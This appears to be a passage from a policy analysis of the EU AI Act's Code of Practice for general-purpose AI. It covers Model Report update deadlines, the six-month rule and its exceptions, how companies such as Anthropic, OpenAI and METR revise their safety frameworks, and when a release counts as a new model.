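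The extension applies only to delivery of the Model Report. The company must still complete the full risk assessment before release, and Commitment 7 requires it to create the report by then. On a literal reading, a company using the extension would be holding back a finished report, and it's hard to see why it would want to. Perhaps the drafters expected companies to spend the three weeks writing up their evidence, but the text doesn't clearly allow that.

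The extension covers updates as well as first reports, so in principle a company could send an update 20 business days after confirming it. But an update about a newly discovered flaw doesn't help to place anything on the market, so the company should have only the usual five days. It is less clear whether the extension covers upgrades. A company places a model on the market only once, which suggests that the extension is for new models and for updates that add a new model to a shared report, but the AI Office could reasonably read it to include major upgrades too.

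The Code gives no procedure for requesting the extension or for deciding whether a company is acting in good faith. A company that wrongly assumes the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith will find out after missing the original deadline, so asking first would be wise.

### The six-month rule

If a model is among a company's most capable models on the market, the company must give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months. Measure 1.2 also requires a full risk assessment each time.

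The Code doesn't state when the six months begin. The natural starting point is the last time the company gave the AI Office the report or an update, because one of the exceptions measures changes to the model from then. On this reading, every update restarts the six months. The company must *provide* the report within that period, so it can't approve the update on the last day and take another five business days to send it.

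The company doesn't owe a six-monthly update in any of these cases:

1. The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the company last provided the report or an update.
2. The company will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
3. The model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk the company has identified.

These exceptions don't affect the general duty to update. A company that learns of a serious jailbreak has to update its report even if it plans to release a better model the following week.

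### A worked calendar

A hypothetical company releases its most capable model on 1 March 2027. The Code doesn't define a business day, so this calendar counts Monday to Friday and ignores public holidays.

| Date | Event | Effect on deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 1 March 2027 | The company releases the model and gives the AI Office the Model Report | Next six-monthly update due by 1 September |
| Mon 12 April | It starts 20 business days of testing for an upgrade that lets the model use a command line | None |
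| Thu 13 May | It approves version 1.1 of the report | The AI Office must have access by 20 May |
| Mon 17 May | It releases the upgrade | None, because the update is already complete |
| Tue 18 May | It sends version 1.1 | Six-monthly date moves to 18 November |
| Mon 12 July | Outside evaluators report a jailbreak that defeats its protections against hacking | The reasonable time starts |
| Wed 14 July | It releases a partial fix | None |
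| Mon 26 July | It reproduces the full finding and starts 20 business days of testing | None |
| Fri 20 August | Testing ends | None |
| Wed 8 September | It approves version 1.2 | The AI Office must have access by 15 September |
| Wed 15 September | It sends version 1.2 | Six-monthly date moves to 15 March 2028 |
| October | It lets the model work slightly longer on each task and judges the effect immaterial | The first exception no longer applies |
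| Wed 15 March 2028 | Six-monthly update due | The AI Office must have version 1.3 |

If the company had used the extension at the original release, it would have sent the interim report on 1 March and the full one by 22 March.

The partial fix on 14 July is a deliberate change to a model on the market, but the company doesn't have to finish a full risk assessment before releasing it. The jailbreak is the reason the documentation needs updating, and the fix only strengthens the model's protections. If the Code required an assessment first, the company would have to leave the vulnerability open for weeks. This reasoning wouldn't apply to a fix that also gave the model new abilities.

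The AI Office receives the update 65 days after the company learned of the jailbreak, and the Code sets a numerical limit for only the last seven of those days. The public may find out earlier, since the company normally can't delay the evaluators' publication by more than 30 business days, in this case until 23 August. The AI Office could then read about the jailbreak in the press more than three weeks before receiving the company's revised assessment.

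If the company's risk committee had to approve the update and didn't meet until 27 October, the company could send it as late as 3 November without breaching the five-day rule. That would be 114 days after the evaluators' email, and the AI Office could object only that the company had not acted within a reasonable time.

A company might also decide that the jailbreak didn't materially undermine its justification, and send no update. Its next report, with a new assessment, would then be due on 18 November, 129 days after the discovery, provided the model had changed in some way since May. If the model hadn't changed, no six-monthly update would be due, and the AI Office might never receive a report that dealt with the jailbreak.

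### Testing the exceptions

The exception for unchanged models applies only if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances "have not changed", whereas the general duty to update depends on *material* changes. The small adjustment in October is therefore enough to make the March update due. A company should already have updated its report for any large change, so the six-month update mainly covers small changes, which may together have become important.

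But the exception applies even when circumstances outside the model have changed. If the model is the same, the company owes no periodic update, even if attackers have become more skilled or researchers have developed a better test. More users or riskier uses don't seem to count as a change in the model's affordances either. The relevant part of the Code's appendix lists the number of users alongside access to tools, which could suggest otherwise, but that list also covers "other systemic risk sources", and Measure 7.6 treats changes in use separately from changes in affordances.

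The exception for an imminent release saves a company from writing two large reports in quick succession. If the company in the calendar plans to release a more capable model on 3 April 2028, it can skip the update due on 15 March. It will have to describe how the new model differs from its other models in the new Model Report, so the AI Office will also learn something about the old model.

If the release then slips to June, the Code doesn't specify what happens to the skipped update. The exception depends on what the company "will" do, so it presumably ends once the company no longer expects to release the new model within a month. The update would then be overdue, and the company would still have several weeks of testing to do. A cautious company would start the assessment anyway unless the release date was firm.

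Companies with a fast release schedule might rarely have to make a periodic update. If a company released a more capable model every six and a half months, the next model would always be about two weeks away when the update for its newest model was due. The older model could stay on sale but might no longer count as one of the company's most capable, so the six-month rule would no longer apply to it. The Code doesn't specify how many models "amongst their respective most capable" covers. It also doesn't specify what the new model has to be better at, so a model with stronger coding skills might count as more capable even if the old one remained more dangerous in biology.

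The exception for similarly safe or safer models is stricter in this respect, because the comparison must hold for every identified systemic risk. A cheaper version of an existing model would fit if it had the same protections, scored no higher on the relevant benchmarks and introduced no new ways of causing harm. Adding a command-line tool could disqualify that version even if the tool affected only the risk of cyberattacks, and the company would then owe the periodic update. The reference model must also still be safe. If the July jailbreak gave the company reason to believe that the original model's risks were unacceptable, it couldn't use that model to exempt the cheaper one.

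### How the six-month rule changed during drafting

The second draft came out on 19 December 2024, according to ActuIA's *Code of good practices for general purpose AI*. It required companies to reassess the risks of released models at least every six months. As possible targets, it proposed rerunning all relevant evaluations for the highest risk tier, and half of those for lower tiers, at the same frequency. It also proposed six-monthly reviews of whether companies were following their Frameworks and whether the Frameworks were still adequate.

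Some stakeholders concluded that they would also have to update every Model Report every six months. The third draft, dated 11 March 2025 in CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), ruled this out by requiring an update only after a material change. Its drafters reported that providers strongly preferred assessments to follow material changes rather than a fixed schedule. Four months later, the final Code restored the six-month interval, but only for each company's most capable models and with the three exceptions.

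The deadline for delivering the first Model Report became steadily more lenient. The second draft set the deadline at release but encouraged providers to send the report two weeks earlier. Providers had worried that an earlier deadline would look like a requirement to get the AI Office's approval. The third draft dropped the encouragement, and the final Code added the option of sending the full report up to three weeks after release.

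### Whether to have fixed intervals at all

*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, the position paper from the German parliament's lobby register that names no author, objected that six-monthly reporting was "not risk-based". The objection was to Framework reviews, but it also applies to Model Reports, because a fixed schedule does not reflect how dangerous a model is.

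This criticism of the second draft was fair, but it applies much less to the final rule, which requires periodic updates only for a company's most capable models, and only if they have changed. The third draft limited the work for models still in development in another way. If such a model posed significant risks, the company had to update its assessment at certain milestones when something material had changed, unless it had completed an assessment in the previous 12 weeks. This rule protected companies from constant reassessment but didn't guarantee the AI Office a report by any particular date.

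The main argument for a fixed interval is that without one, updates depend on the company noticing a problem and admitting that it matters. Companies will sometimes miss problems, and admitting one can be expensive. A six-month deadline applies even when a company has noticed nothing or has persuaded itself that nothing is wrong. It's also easier to enforce, because the AI Office can see that a report is late without having to show what the company knew and when.

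So a fixed interval seems worth keeping, but it does little to shorten the slowest part of the process, the time between discovering a problem and approving an update. Requiring an interim report when a company discovers a serious problem would be a better remedy. The Code already lets companies release models with an interim report before delivering the full paperwork. In the calendar above, the company could have sent the AI Office a short report in July, two months before the full update, explaining which part of the risk justification was in doubt and what the company was doing about it.

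## How signatories have revised their safety frameworks

A Framework covers a whole company, so it changes more slowly than the Model Reports that rely on it. Measure 1.3 of the Code requires a signatory to assess its Framework at least once a year and keep it current in between. Several companies publish documents that resemble Frameworks, which lets outsiders follow Framework revisions more closely than changes to Model Reports. However, it is often unclear whether a published document is the one the AI Office receives.

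### When a company must act

Updating a Framework and assessing it are separate duties. A signatory must update its Framework "as appropriate", even without a material change, to keep the information in it current and the Framework "at least state-of-the-art". For example, if a company moves responsibility for a risk from one executive to another, or now expects a dangerous capability in 2027 instead of 2029, it should correct the outdated information in its Framework.

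An assessment is a larger exercise, in which the company examines whether its Framework works and whether it has followed it. It must do this every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined, or will undermine, the Framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it. Samwald and colleagues give three examples of such grounds:

- The company is going to change how it develops models, and can foresee that this will make the risks of at least one model unacceptable. It might, for instance, plan to let its models run most of its training experiments without human review.
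- A serious incident or near miss, involving one of its models or a similar one, probably indicates that at least one of its models poses an unacceptable risk.
- The risks from at least one of its models have changed materially, or are likely to. Its protections may have become less effective, or the model may have developed new capabilities or propensities.

Many events that make a Model Report out of date will also call for a Framework assessment. Suppose a jailbreak defeats a model's protections against hacking. The company has to explain in the Model Report whether that model's risks are still acceptable, while the Framework assessment has to examine whether the company's rules let it trust a weak protection, for example by requiring only 200 hours of attempted jailbreaks before release. If the company concludes that the rules were sound and the testers missed something, it might update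 only the report.

If an assessment shows that the Framework needs changing, the company must change it without undue delay. Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog describing how and why the Framework changed. Under Measure 1.4, the company then has five business days from confirming the update to give the AI Office unredacted access to the Framework. Measure 1.4 has no equivalent of the national security exception for Model Reports.

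### What an assessment covers

The company first judges whether its processes are adequate for the risks its models pose. It has to consider how it develops and releases models now, how people use them, and how it expects this to change over the next 12 months. If a company plans to release an autonomous research agent in the spring, its autumn assessment therefore has to cover whether its tests work well for that agent as well as for chatbots.

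The signatory then lists every instance since the last assessment in which it didn't follow its Framework, explains why, and identifies anything it must do to keep following it. If this reveals a risk of future lapses, the signatory must make a remediation plan.

In October 2024, before the Code existed, Anthropic published a similar review of the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks from AI. Anthropic reported that it had missed a three-month deadline for its latest evaluations by three days. Some evaluations also lacked basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as giving it several attempts at a task. Those in one domain weren't designed to establish the safety buffer that the policy called for. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

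It also changed some of the rules it had failed to follow. It extended the interval between evaluations to six months, because shorter intervals had led to rushed testing, and replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates of how capabilities would grow. These changes may have been sensible, but they show a weakness in any adherence review, since a company can fix a breach by loosening the rule it broke. Under the Code, the company would also have to judge whether the looser rule was adequate, but it would make that judgement itself.

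The AI Office may never see a Framework assessment, because Measure 1.4 covers only Frameworks and their updates. A company that found several breaches and decided not to change its Framework would not have to send the Office anything. The Office would see the company's reasoning only if it knew to ask, as with a decision not to update a Model Report.

### A year from the release of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models took effect. Counting from that release, OpenAI's first annual Framework assessment was due by 7 August 2026, five days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. If OpenAI had found a gap and approved a revised Framework on 4 September, it would have had to give the AI Office access by 11 September.

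The due date for the annual assessment is uncertain because the Code counts the 12 months from placing "the model" on the market, and most signatories have several models. If every release restarted the 12 months, a company with a new model every few months would never owe an assessment, which can't be what the drafters intended. If every release started a separate 12-month period, the company would have several due dates a year, although one assessment of a company-wide Framework could presumably cover them all. A single annual cycle that begins with the first model is the simplest workable interpretation.

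The Code also doesn't specify whether an early assessment resets the cycle. Suppose an incident had led OpenAI to assess its Framework on 15 January 2026. Read literally, the measure would still require another assessment by 7 August, because the deadline runs from the release. If the January assessment reset the cycle, the next would be due in January 2027. A company could avoid the question by assessing its Framework on a fixed date each year and treating any assessment after an incident as extra.

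### How to write an update procedure

METR's example Framework includes an update procedure that companies can adapt. METR issued version 1.0 in April 2025, based on the Code's third draft, and version 1.1 in August to match the final Code. In November it released version 1.2, which also draws on SB 53, California's frontier AI transparency law.

Much of the procedure closely follows Measure 1.3, including the three grounds for an early assessment. In the August version, the 12 months ran from when a model was made available on the market. In the November version, METR dropped the reference to a release and required an assessment "at least every 12 months", which is easier to apply when a company has many models.

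The November version also requires the risk oversight and assurance functions to approve Framework updates. In METR's template, these functions are typically a board committee and the head of internal audit. Naming the approvers allows the AI Office to establish when the company confirmed an update and whether it sent the update on time.

Another addition, from California's SB 53, is a commitment to publish any materially modified framework within 30 days, with a justification. The Code has no such deadline, so when a company is covered by both, the public may learn more about a revision through the Californian law than through the Code.

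METR's changelog is a good example of how to record changes. The November entry lists clearer definitions of the loss-of-control tiers, 92 additional footnotes, and the removal of two examples of risk acceptance decisions that "appeared noncompliant" with the Code. It also links to a line-by-line comparison with the previous version. But the front page gives 18 November as the date of the last update, while the changelog gives 26 November. In a real Framework, this discrepancy could decide whether the company had met its deadline, because if it had confirmed the update on 18 November, it would have had to give the AI Office access by the 25th.

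Copying the template would not be enough to satisfy Measure 1.3. METR states that it does not believe the template is state-of-the-art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. METR also deliberately left parts of the template for companies to fill in, including the risk tier for harmful manipulation in the August version.

### Which document is the Framework?

Anthropic has published two documents that could serve as its framework under the Code. When it announced in July 2025 that it would sign the Code, Anthropic described the Code's Frameworks as building on its RSP. In December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, mainly to comply with SB 53. Two months later, Anthropic (2026) listed the EU's codes of practice among the requirements it addresses through public documents, including the Compliance Framework. By July 2026, Anthropic was describing the Compliance Framework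 as its framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and the RSP as its voluntary policy.

Anthropic therefore probably treats the Compliance Framework as its Framework under the Code, or as the basis for it, although it doesn't call it that in any of these statements. The Compliance Framework's contents also fit the Code better than the RSP's, because it covers all four risks that the Code prescribes, whereas the RSP has no thresholds for cyberattacks or harmful manipulation.

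Anthropic's document may already have changed. In the December announcement, Anthropic listed the risks covered as cyberattacks, weapons, and sabotage and loss of control. The July 2026 description also includes harmful manipulation. Either Anthropic extended the document or the announcement omitted that risk. If the document is Anthropic's Framework under the Code and Anthropic did extend it, Measure 1.3 required a dated changelog entry explaining why.

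The table compares Anthropic's documents with those of three other signatories, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. For those three, it gives the versions current in November 2025, the date of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares how AI companies manage risk.

| Company | Public document | Version | Main risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | First published December 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation |
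| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, April 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
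| xAI | Risk Management Framework | August 2025 | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control |

The frameworks differ most clearly on harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind added it to its framework in September 2025, two months after the Code appeared. The timing suggests that the Code may have influenced this change but doesn't prove it. In April 2025, OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category. The Code requires measurable tiers for harmful manipulation, so OpenAI's public document could not have been a complete Framework on its own. OpenAI would have needed to give the AI Office a fuller version or a supplement.

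xAI's public document had a different gap. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI linked releases to benchmark scores and could restrict some functions to trusted users, but didn't explicitly define how it decided whether to release a model. It argued that the benefits of a release "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". The Code requires criteria for that decision, so xAI owes the AI Office a clearer rule than the one it published.

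### Five versions in 19 weeks

Although the RSP is voluntary, it offers the most detailed public record of how a signatory revises its safety rules. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026:

| Version | Effective date | Main changes | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry; adds safety roadmaps and regular risk reports | One company can't contain the risk alone |
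| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarifies the threshold for automated AI research; confirms that Anthropic may pause development even when the policy doesn't require it | Readers found the wording unclear |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers | None in the changelog |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; refines the rules for updates between risk reports | To match the threat of concern more closely |
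| 3.4 | 8 July | Revises the automated research threshold again; limits who must receive fully unredacted risk reports | Problems with the definition; need to restrict sensitive information as the company grows |

The changelogs vary in quality. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest entry explains most of its five changes in some detail. The entry for version 3.2 describes new powers for the Trust, an independent body that helps elect Anthropic's board, but doesn't explain why Anthropic granted them. That would fall short of Measure 1.3, which requires changelogs to describe both "how and why" a framework changed. Anthropic published marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1 to 3.3, but not for the February rewrite, which changed too much for a comparison to help much.

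Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for its Responsible Scaling Policy propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. If a Framework under the Code had the same procedure, board approval would confirm the update and start the five business days for giving the AI Office access to it.

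One way to cross the threshold for automated AI research is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Anthropic gave an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

Version 3.4 addresses a case that this leaves open. Suppose progress would have slowed from a ninefold to a threefold gain per year without AI's help, but AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has doubled the pace, since a ninefold gain would take two years at the slower rate (3 × 3 = 9). But overall progress is no faster than before, so under version 3.4 the company hasn't crossed the threshold. Anthropic reasons that the slowdown and AI's contribution could keep offsetting each other, whereas the threshold is meant to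 detect the start of a dramatic acceleration.

That choice is defensible, but it excludes cases where AI is already doing a great deal to advance AI research. A company also has the strongest incentive to revise a threshold when its models are close to it. In February 2026, before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out confidently that its models had crossed an earlier version of the threshold.

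The Code doesn't prohibit such a change to a Framework. A signatory would have to explain it in the changelog and give the AI Office the new text within five business days of approving it. The Office could then compare the two definitions and ask whether the signatory's latest model would have met the old one.

### The commitment to pause

The most consequential change in the February rewrite was the removal of Anthropic's promise to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces this promise to the original 2023 policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

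From version 3.0 of its safety framework onwards, Anthropic lists the protections it thinks the whole industry needs, but states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own plans are more modest, and many of them appear in a roadmap of public goals that it says are not hard commitments.

The main argument for the change is that catastrophic risk depends on what every leading developer does. If a careful company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, those others would set the pace of development, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

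Anthropic also gave practical reasons. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that their risks were low. But those tests couldn't show that the risks were high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. A single company might be unable to provide some of the protections envisaged for later models. The research organisation RAND had judged the highest level of security for model weights (the files that contain a trained model) to be "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined those later requirements loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

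These are serious arguments, and it was more honest to withdraw the promise openly than to dilute it. But a promise to pause is most valuable when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, and the new policy gives Anthropic more freedom to continue in that situation. Anthropic still commits to delaying development in some circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model, has a clear lead over its competitors and can't make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The rewrite also strengthened its disclosure commitments by introducing regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases.

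### Could a signatory make the same change to its Framework?

Measure 1.3 applies only to the Framework. If Anthropic's Framework under the Code is its Compliance Framework, Anthropic didn't breach the measure by withdrawing a promise from a separate voluntary policy.

If a signatory removed a similar promise from its Framework, the AI Office could argue that the Framework was no longer "at least state-of-the-art", because a binding commitment to pause was at the forefront of AI governance and removing it would be a step backwards. The signatory could reply that the standard applies to the Framework as a whole, and that published risk reports with outside review are an advance. Under one of the Code's recitals, a new approach can advance the state of the art if the signatory demonstrates that it is more efficient and at least as safe. The signatory would need evidence for this, which the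 AI Office could ask to see.

The standard could also fall, because the Code measures it against what providers accept as best practice. If all providers abandoned a safeguard, it would be harder to argue that best practice required it. Keeping a record of what companies did when the Code was new is one way to guard against this. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched companies' practices to the Code's safety and security measures in July 2025.

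Measure 4.2 of the Code prohibits a signatory from proceeding with a model while its risks are unacceptable, even if the signatory's competitors are less careful. This preserves much of the promise that Anthropic withdrew, although each company still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A signatory that wanted such a clause in its Framework would have to justify it to the AI Office.

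An earlier change to the RSP would also have been harder to make in a Framework. In May 2025, when it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" protections, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that jailbreaks were a likelier route to misuse. The Code requires signatories to address insider threats in their security goals, and its definition of those threats includes senior managers and members of the research team. A company could still argue about how much protection was proportionate, but it couldn't exclude its most capable insiders entirely.

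Signatories could also develop a shared view of what a good Framework contains. According to the European Commission, they have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code coherently. Forecasts would be a suitable subject for the taskforce, because the Code allows companies to use forecasts and surveys produced with other providers when they estimate how soon their models will reach a higher risk tier. A shared forecast would make it easier to spot a company whose own estimate was unusually late, and the AI Office could ask that company to explain its assumptions. The taskforce would be less suitable for deciding what counts as state-of-the-art, because its members would be setting the standard for their own Frameworks.

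## Successive releases: new model, new version or no material change

AI companies now release improved models every few weeks or months. Each time, a signatory has to decide what the release means for its Model Reports. It has three options:

| Treatment | When it applies | What the signatory owes |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The release comes from a new large pre-training run | A full risk assessment and a new Model Report, with access for the AI Office by the day of release |
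| New version, updated report | The change materially undermines the existing risk justification | A full risk assessment and an updated report before release, with access for the AI Office within five business days of confirming it |
| New version, same report | The existing justification still holds | No immediate update, though a six-monthly one may fall due |

If a company makes a model much more dangerous, it has to finish a full risk assessment before release, whether it calls the result a new model or a new version. For a new model, it must also notify the Commission and publish a separate summary of the training data, and the AI Office may get the Model Report a few days sooner. A company saves more work by judging that a change isn't material, because it can then release the change without a new full assessment.

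### One pre-training run, one model

A model acquires its general abilities in pre-training, from a very large body of data. In post-training, its developer teaches it to follow instructions, reason through problems or use tools. Many releases that look like new products come from further post-training of an existing base model.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's lifecycle as starting when its large pre-training run begins. Anything the provider, or others acting on its behalf, later does to the model belongs to the same lifecycle and doesn't create a new model, whether it happens before or after release. The Commission chose this broad definition because common techniques make it hard to distinguish one model from another. For example, distillation trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, and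 merging combines the weights of several models. The guidelines don't bind companies, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

In a later FAQ, the European Commission explained that a release marketed as a new model may legally be a version of an old one. Outsiders may need unpublished details of the training process to tell which it is. The Commission presents this approach as its position "for now". It wanted legal certainty, and it thinks the technology is changing too fast to define which modifications are big enough to create a new model.

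A provider can therefore do a lot of further training without creating a new model. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and later uses another 4 × 10^25 to teach it to reason. This doubles the training compute, but the Commission would still regard the result as the same model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, confirms that the compute threshold for creating a new model applies only to other companies that modify the original.

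Further training can change a model's legal status. A model pre-trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP is below the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. If post-training after release adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, and the company has to notify the Commission. For this reason, the guidelines tell providers to monitor their compute throughout the model's lifecycle.

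The definition is easy to apply for anyone who knows how the company trained the model, and a company can't avoid its duties by giving a new model a name that suggests a minor update. But it groups together versions that may have little in common. The Code partly makes up for this because its test for updating a Model Report depends on the risk justification, so a version that is far more dangerous than its predecessor needs a new assessment even if they share a pre-training run.

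### When another company modifies the model

Different rules apply if a company modifies someone else's model. The company becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission looks at whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

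For an original model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A modifier that neither knows nor can estimate the original figure has to use a third of the systemic-risk threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which in this example is a sixth of the limit that would otherwise apply.

If a company modifies a systemic-risk model beyond the limit, the Commission presumes that the modified model is also a systemic-risk model. The company then has to notify the Commission and take on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of many smaller modifications. A signatory whose customers fine-tune its model would be unwise to leave those out of its own risk assessment.

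Customers often fine-tune a model through the provider's interface, without holding a copy of it. The Commission decides case by case who counts as the modifier, and suggests that control over the model's weights may be an important factor.

### Similarly safe or safer models

Companies often release cheaper or faster variants of a model they have already assessed. Appendix 2 of the Code relieves them of some duties if the new release poses no materially greater risk than a "safe reference model". The comparison is between individual versions, so it can cover two versions of one model as well as two different models. Companies compare each risk separately, so a release might qualify for relief on biological weapons risk but not on cyberattack risk.

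A model can serve as a safe reference model if it meets three conditions:

- **History.** Either the model was on the market before the Code appeared on 10 July 2025, or it has passed a full risk assessment and the AI Office has its Model Report.
- **Visibility.** The signatory knows enough about the model's design, abilities and protections. The Code assumes this for the signatory's own models, and for others if the signatory has all the information it would need to assess them itself, including the weights.
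- **No contrary evidence.** The signatory has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

Older models can meet the history condition without ever having gone through the Code's assessment. A company might use the Commission's broad definition of a model to argue that a version released in 2026 was also "on the market" in June 2025, because it shares a pre-training run with a version that was. The single-version rule seems to prevent this, since the 2026 version itself was not on the market then.

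The new release then has to pass three tests against the reference model:

1. After identifying the risks, the signatory doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. On relevant, up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, the release scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
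3. The signatory knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or protections that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reason to suspect one.

The margin of error in a benchmark comparison depends on the number of tasks. If two models each solve about half of 500 independent tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500), or about 3.2 percentage points. The 95% margin is roughly 6 points either way, so a real gain of 5 points could easily go undetected. With 5,000 tasks, the margin shrinks to about 2 points. Samwald and colleagues require a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for this kind of uncertainty, so a company that used the smaller benchmark would need clearly lower scores, or other evidence, before relying on the exemption.

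A release that passes can later become a reference model, once the AI Office has its Model Report. Small gains can add up along a chain of releases, just as they can between updates to a Model Report. Appendix 2 doesn't require a comparison with the first model in the chain, but a careful company would make one.

A signatory with a similarly safe or safer model no longer has to:

- involve independent external evaluators in the risk assessment, for the risk in question;
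- give external evaluators free access after release, again for that risk;
- send the AI Office a six-monthly update, if the model qualifies for every identified risk;
- publish a summary of the Model Report, or of its Framework if all its models qualify.

The company must still carry out the full risk assessment, produce the Model Report, monitor the model and report incidents. Most of the requirements it can skip involve scrutiny by people outside the company. This exemption makes sense for a weaker copy of a well-tested model, but the company itself decides whether a model qualifies. The AI Office can check that decision because the company must justify it in the Model Report.

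If the reference model loses its status, for example because researchers find that its protections don't work, the company has six months from learning of this to find another reference model or carry out the work it skipped, such as external evaluations. It might have replaced the newer model by then. The general duty to update a Model Report still applies in the meantime, so the company couldn't wait if the same flaw undermined the newer model's risk justification.

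### One report for several models

A Model Report normally covers all versions of one model that are on the market or about to be. Measure 7.1 requires it to describe those versions and how their protections and risks differ. Because the Commission counts everything from one pre-training run as a single model, many product families already fall under one report each.

Separate models can share a report only if readers can't understand the risk assessment and mitigation for one without referring to the others. Suppose a company pre-trains a large model and a small one separately, and tests the large one thoroughly. It then argues that the small one is safe because it has the same protections and is weaker at everything. That argument depends on the large model's test results, so a combined report would be appropriate. If the company had assessed the two models independently, they would need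 separate reports even if they shared a brand.

Companies can also avoid repetition by referring in one Model Report to information they have already given the AI Office in another. This may be better than a combined report when two models will develop separately, because every material change to either model would require a new edition of the combined report, and the AI Office would have to work out from the changelog which model had changed.

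### GPT-5 and the August 2025 cut-off

The Commission's definition of a model also determines when the law starts to apply to a release. GPT-5 came out five days after the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect. Those duties include publishing a summary of the training content. According to *OpenAI's EU AI Act Statement Skips Training Data*, the Euractiv journalist Maximilian Henning reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 appeared to lack this summary.

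Critics soon made the same complaint about other companies. In December, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) objected that GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series models all lacked a meaningful summary, and that OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of their training data in model cards. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that researchers looking for summaries to assess found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

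The dispute was about training data and did not show whether OpenAI had sent the AI Office a Model Report for GPT-5. But the legal question is the same for both documents. OpenAI had to comply from the day of release if GPT-5 came from a new pre-training run, but could use the transitional period until August 2027 if GPT-5 was a further development of a model already on the market before 2 August 2025.

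The release date therefore doesn't settle the matter, although the critics relied heavily on it. In its FAQ, the European Commission accepts that the transitional period may still cover "a 'release' happening now". On that reading, a company could keep improving a base model from early 2025 and release a far more capable version in July 2027 without yet having to meet the Act's obligations for it. It's hard to believe legislators intended this. The gap will close in August 2027, and until then its main limit is that companies have to pre-train a new base model if they want a better one.

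OpenAI has been clearer about GPT-5.2, a later model. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), OpenAI says that the model is not a modified or fine-tuned version of an earlier one and that it reached the EU market on 11 December 2025. OpenAI therefore can't claim the transitional period for GPT-5.2. The first version of the summary is dated 30 July 2026, 231 days after the release and three days before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

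GPT-5's status also affects the deadline for OpenAI's first annual Framework assessment. If the 12 months run from GPT-5's release, the assessment was due by 7 August 2026. If GPT-5 falls under the transitional rule, the period could instead run from GPT-5.2's release, which would move the deadline to 11 December.

### Which OpenAI releases are new models?

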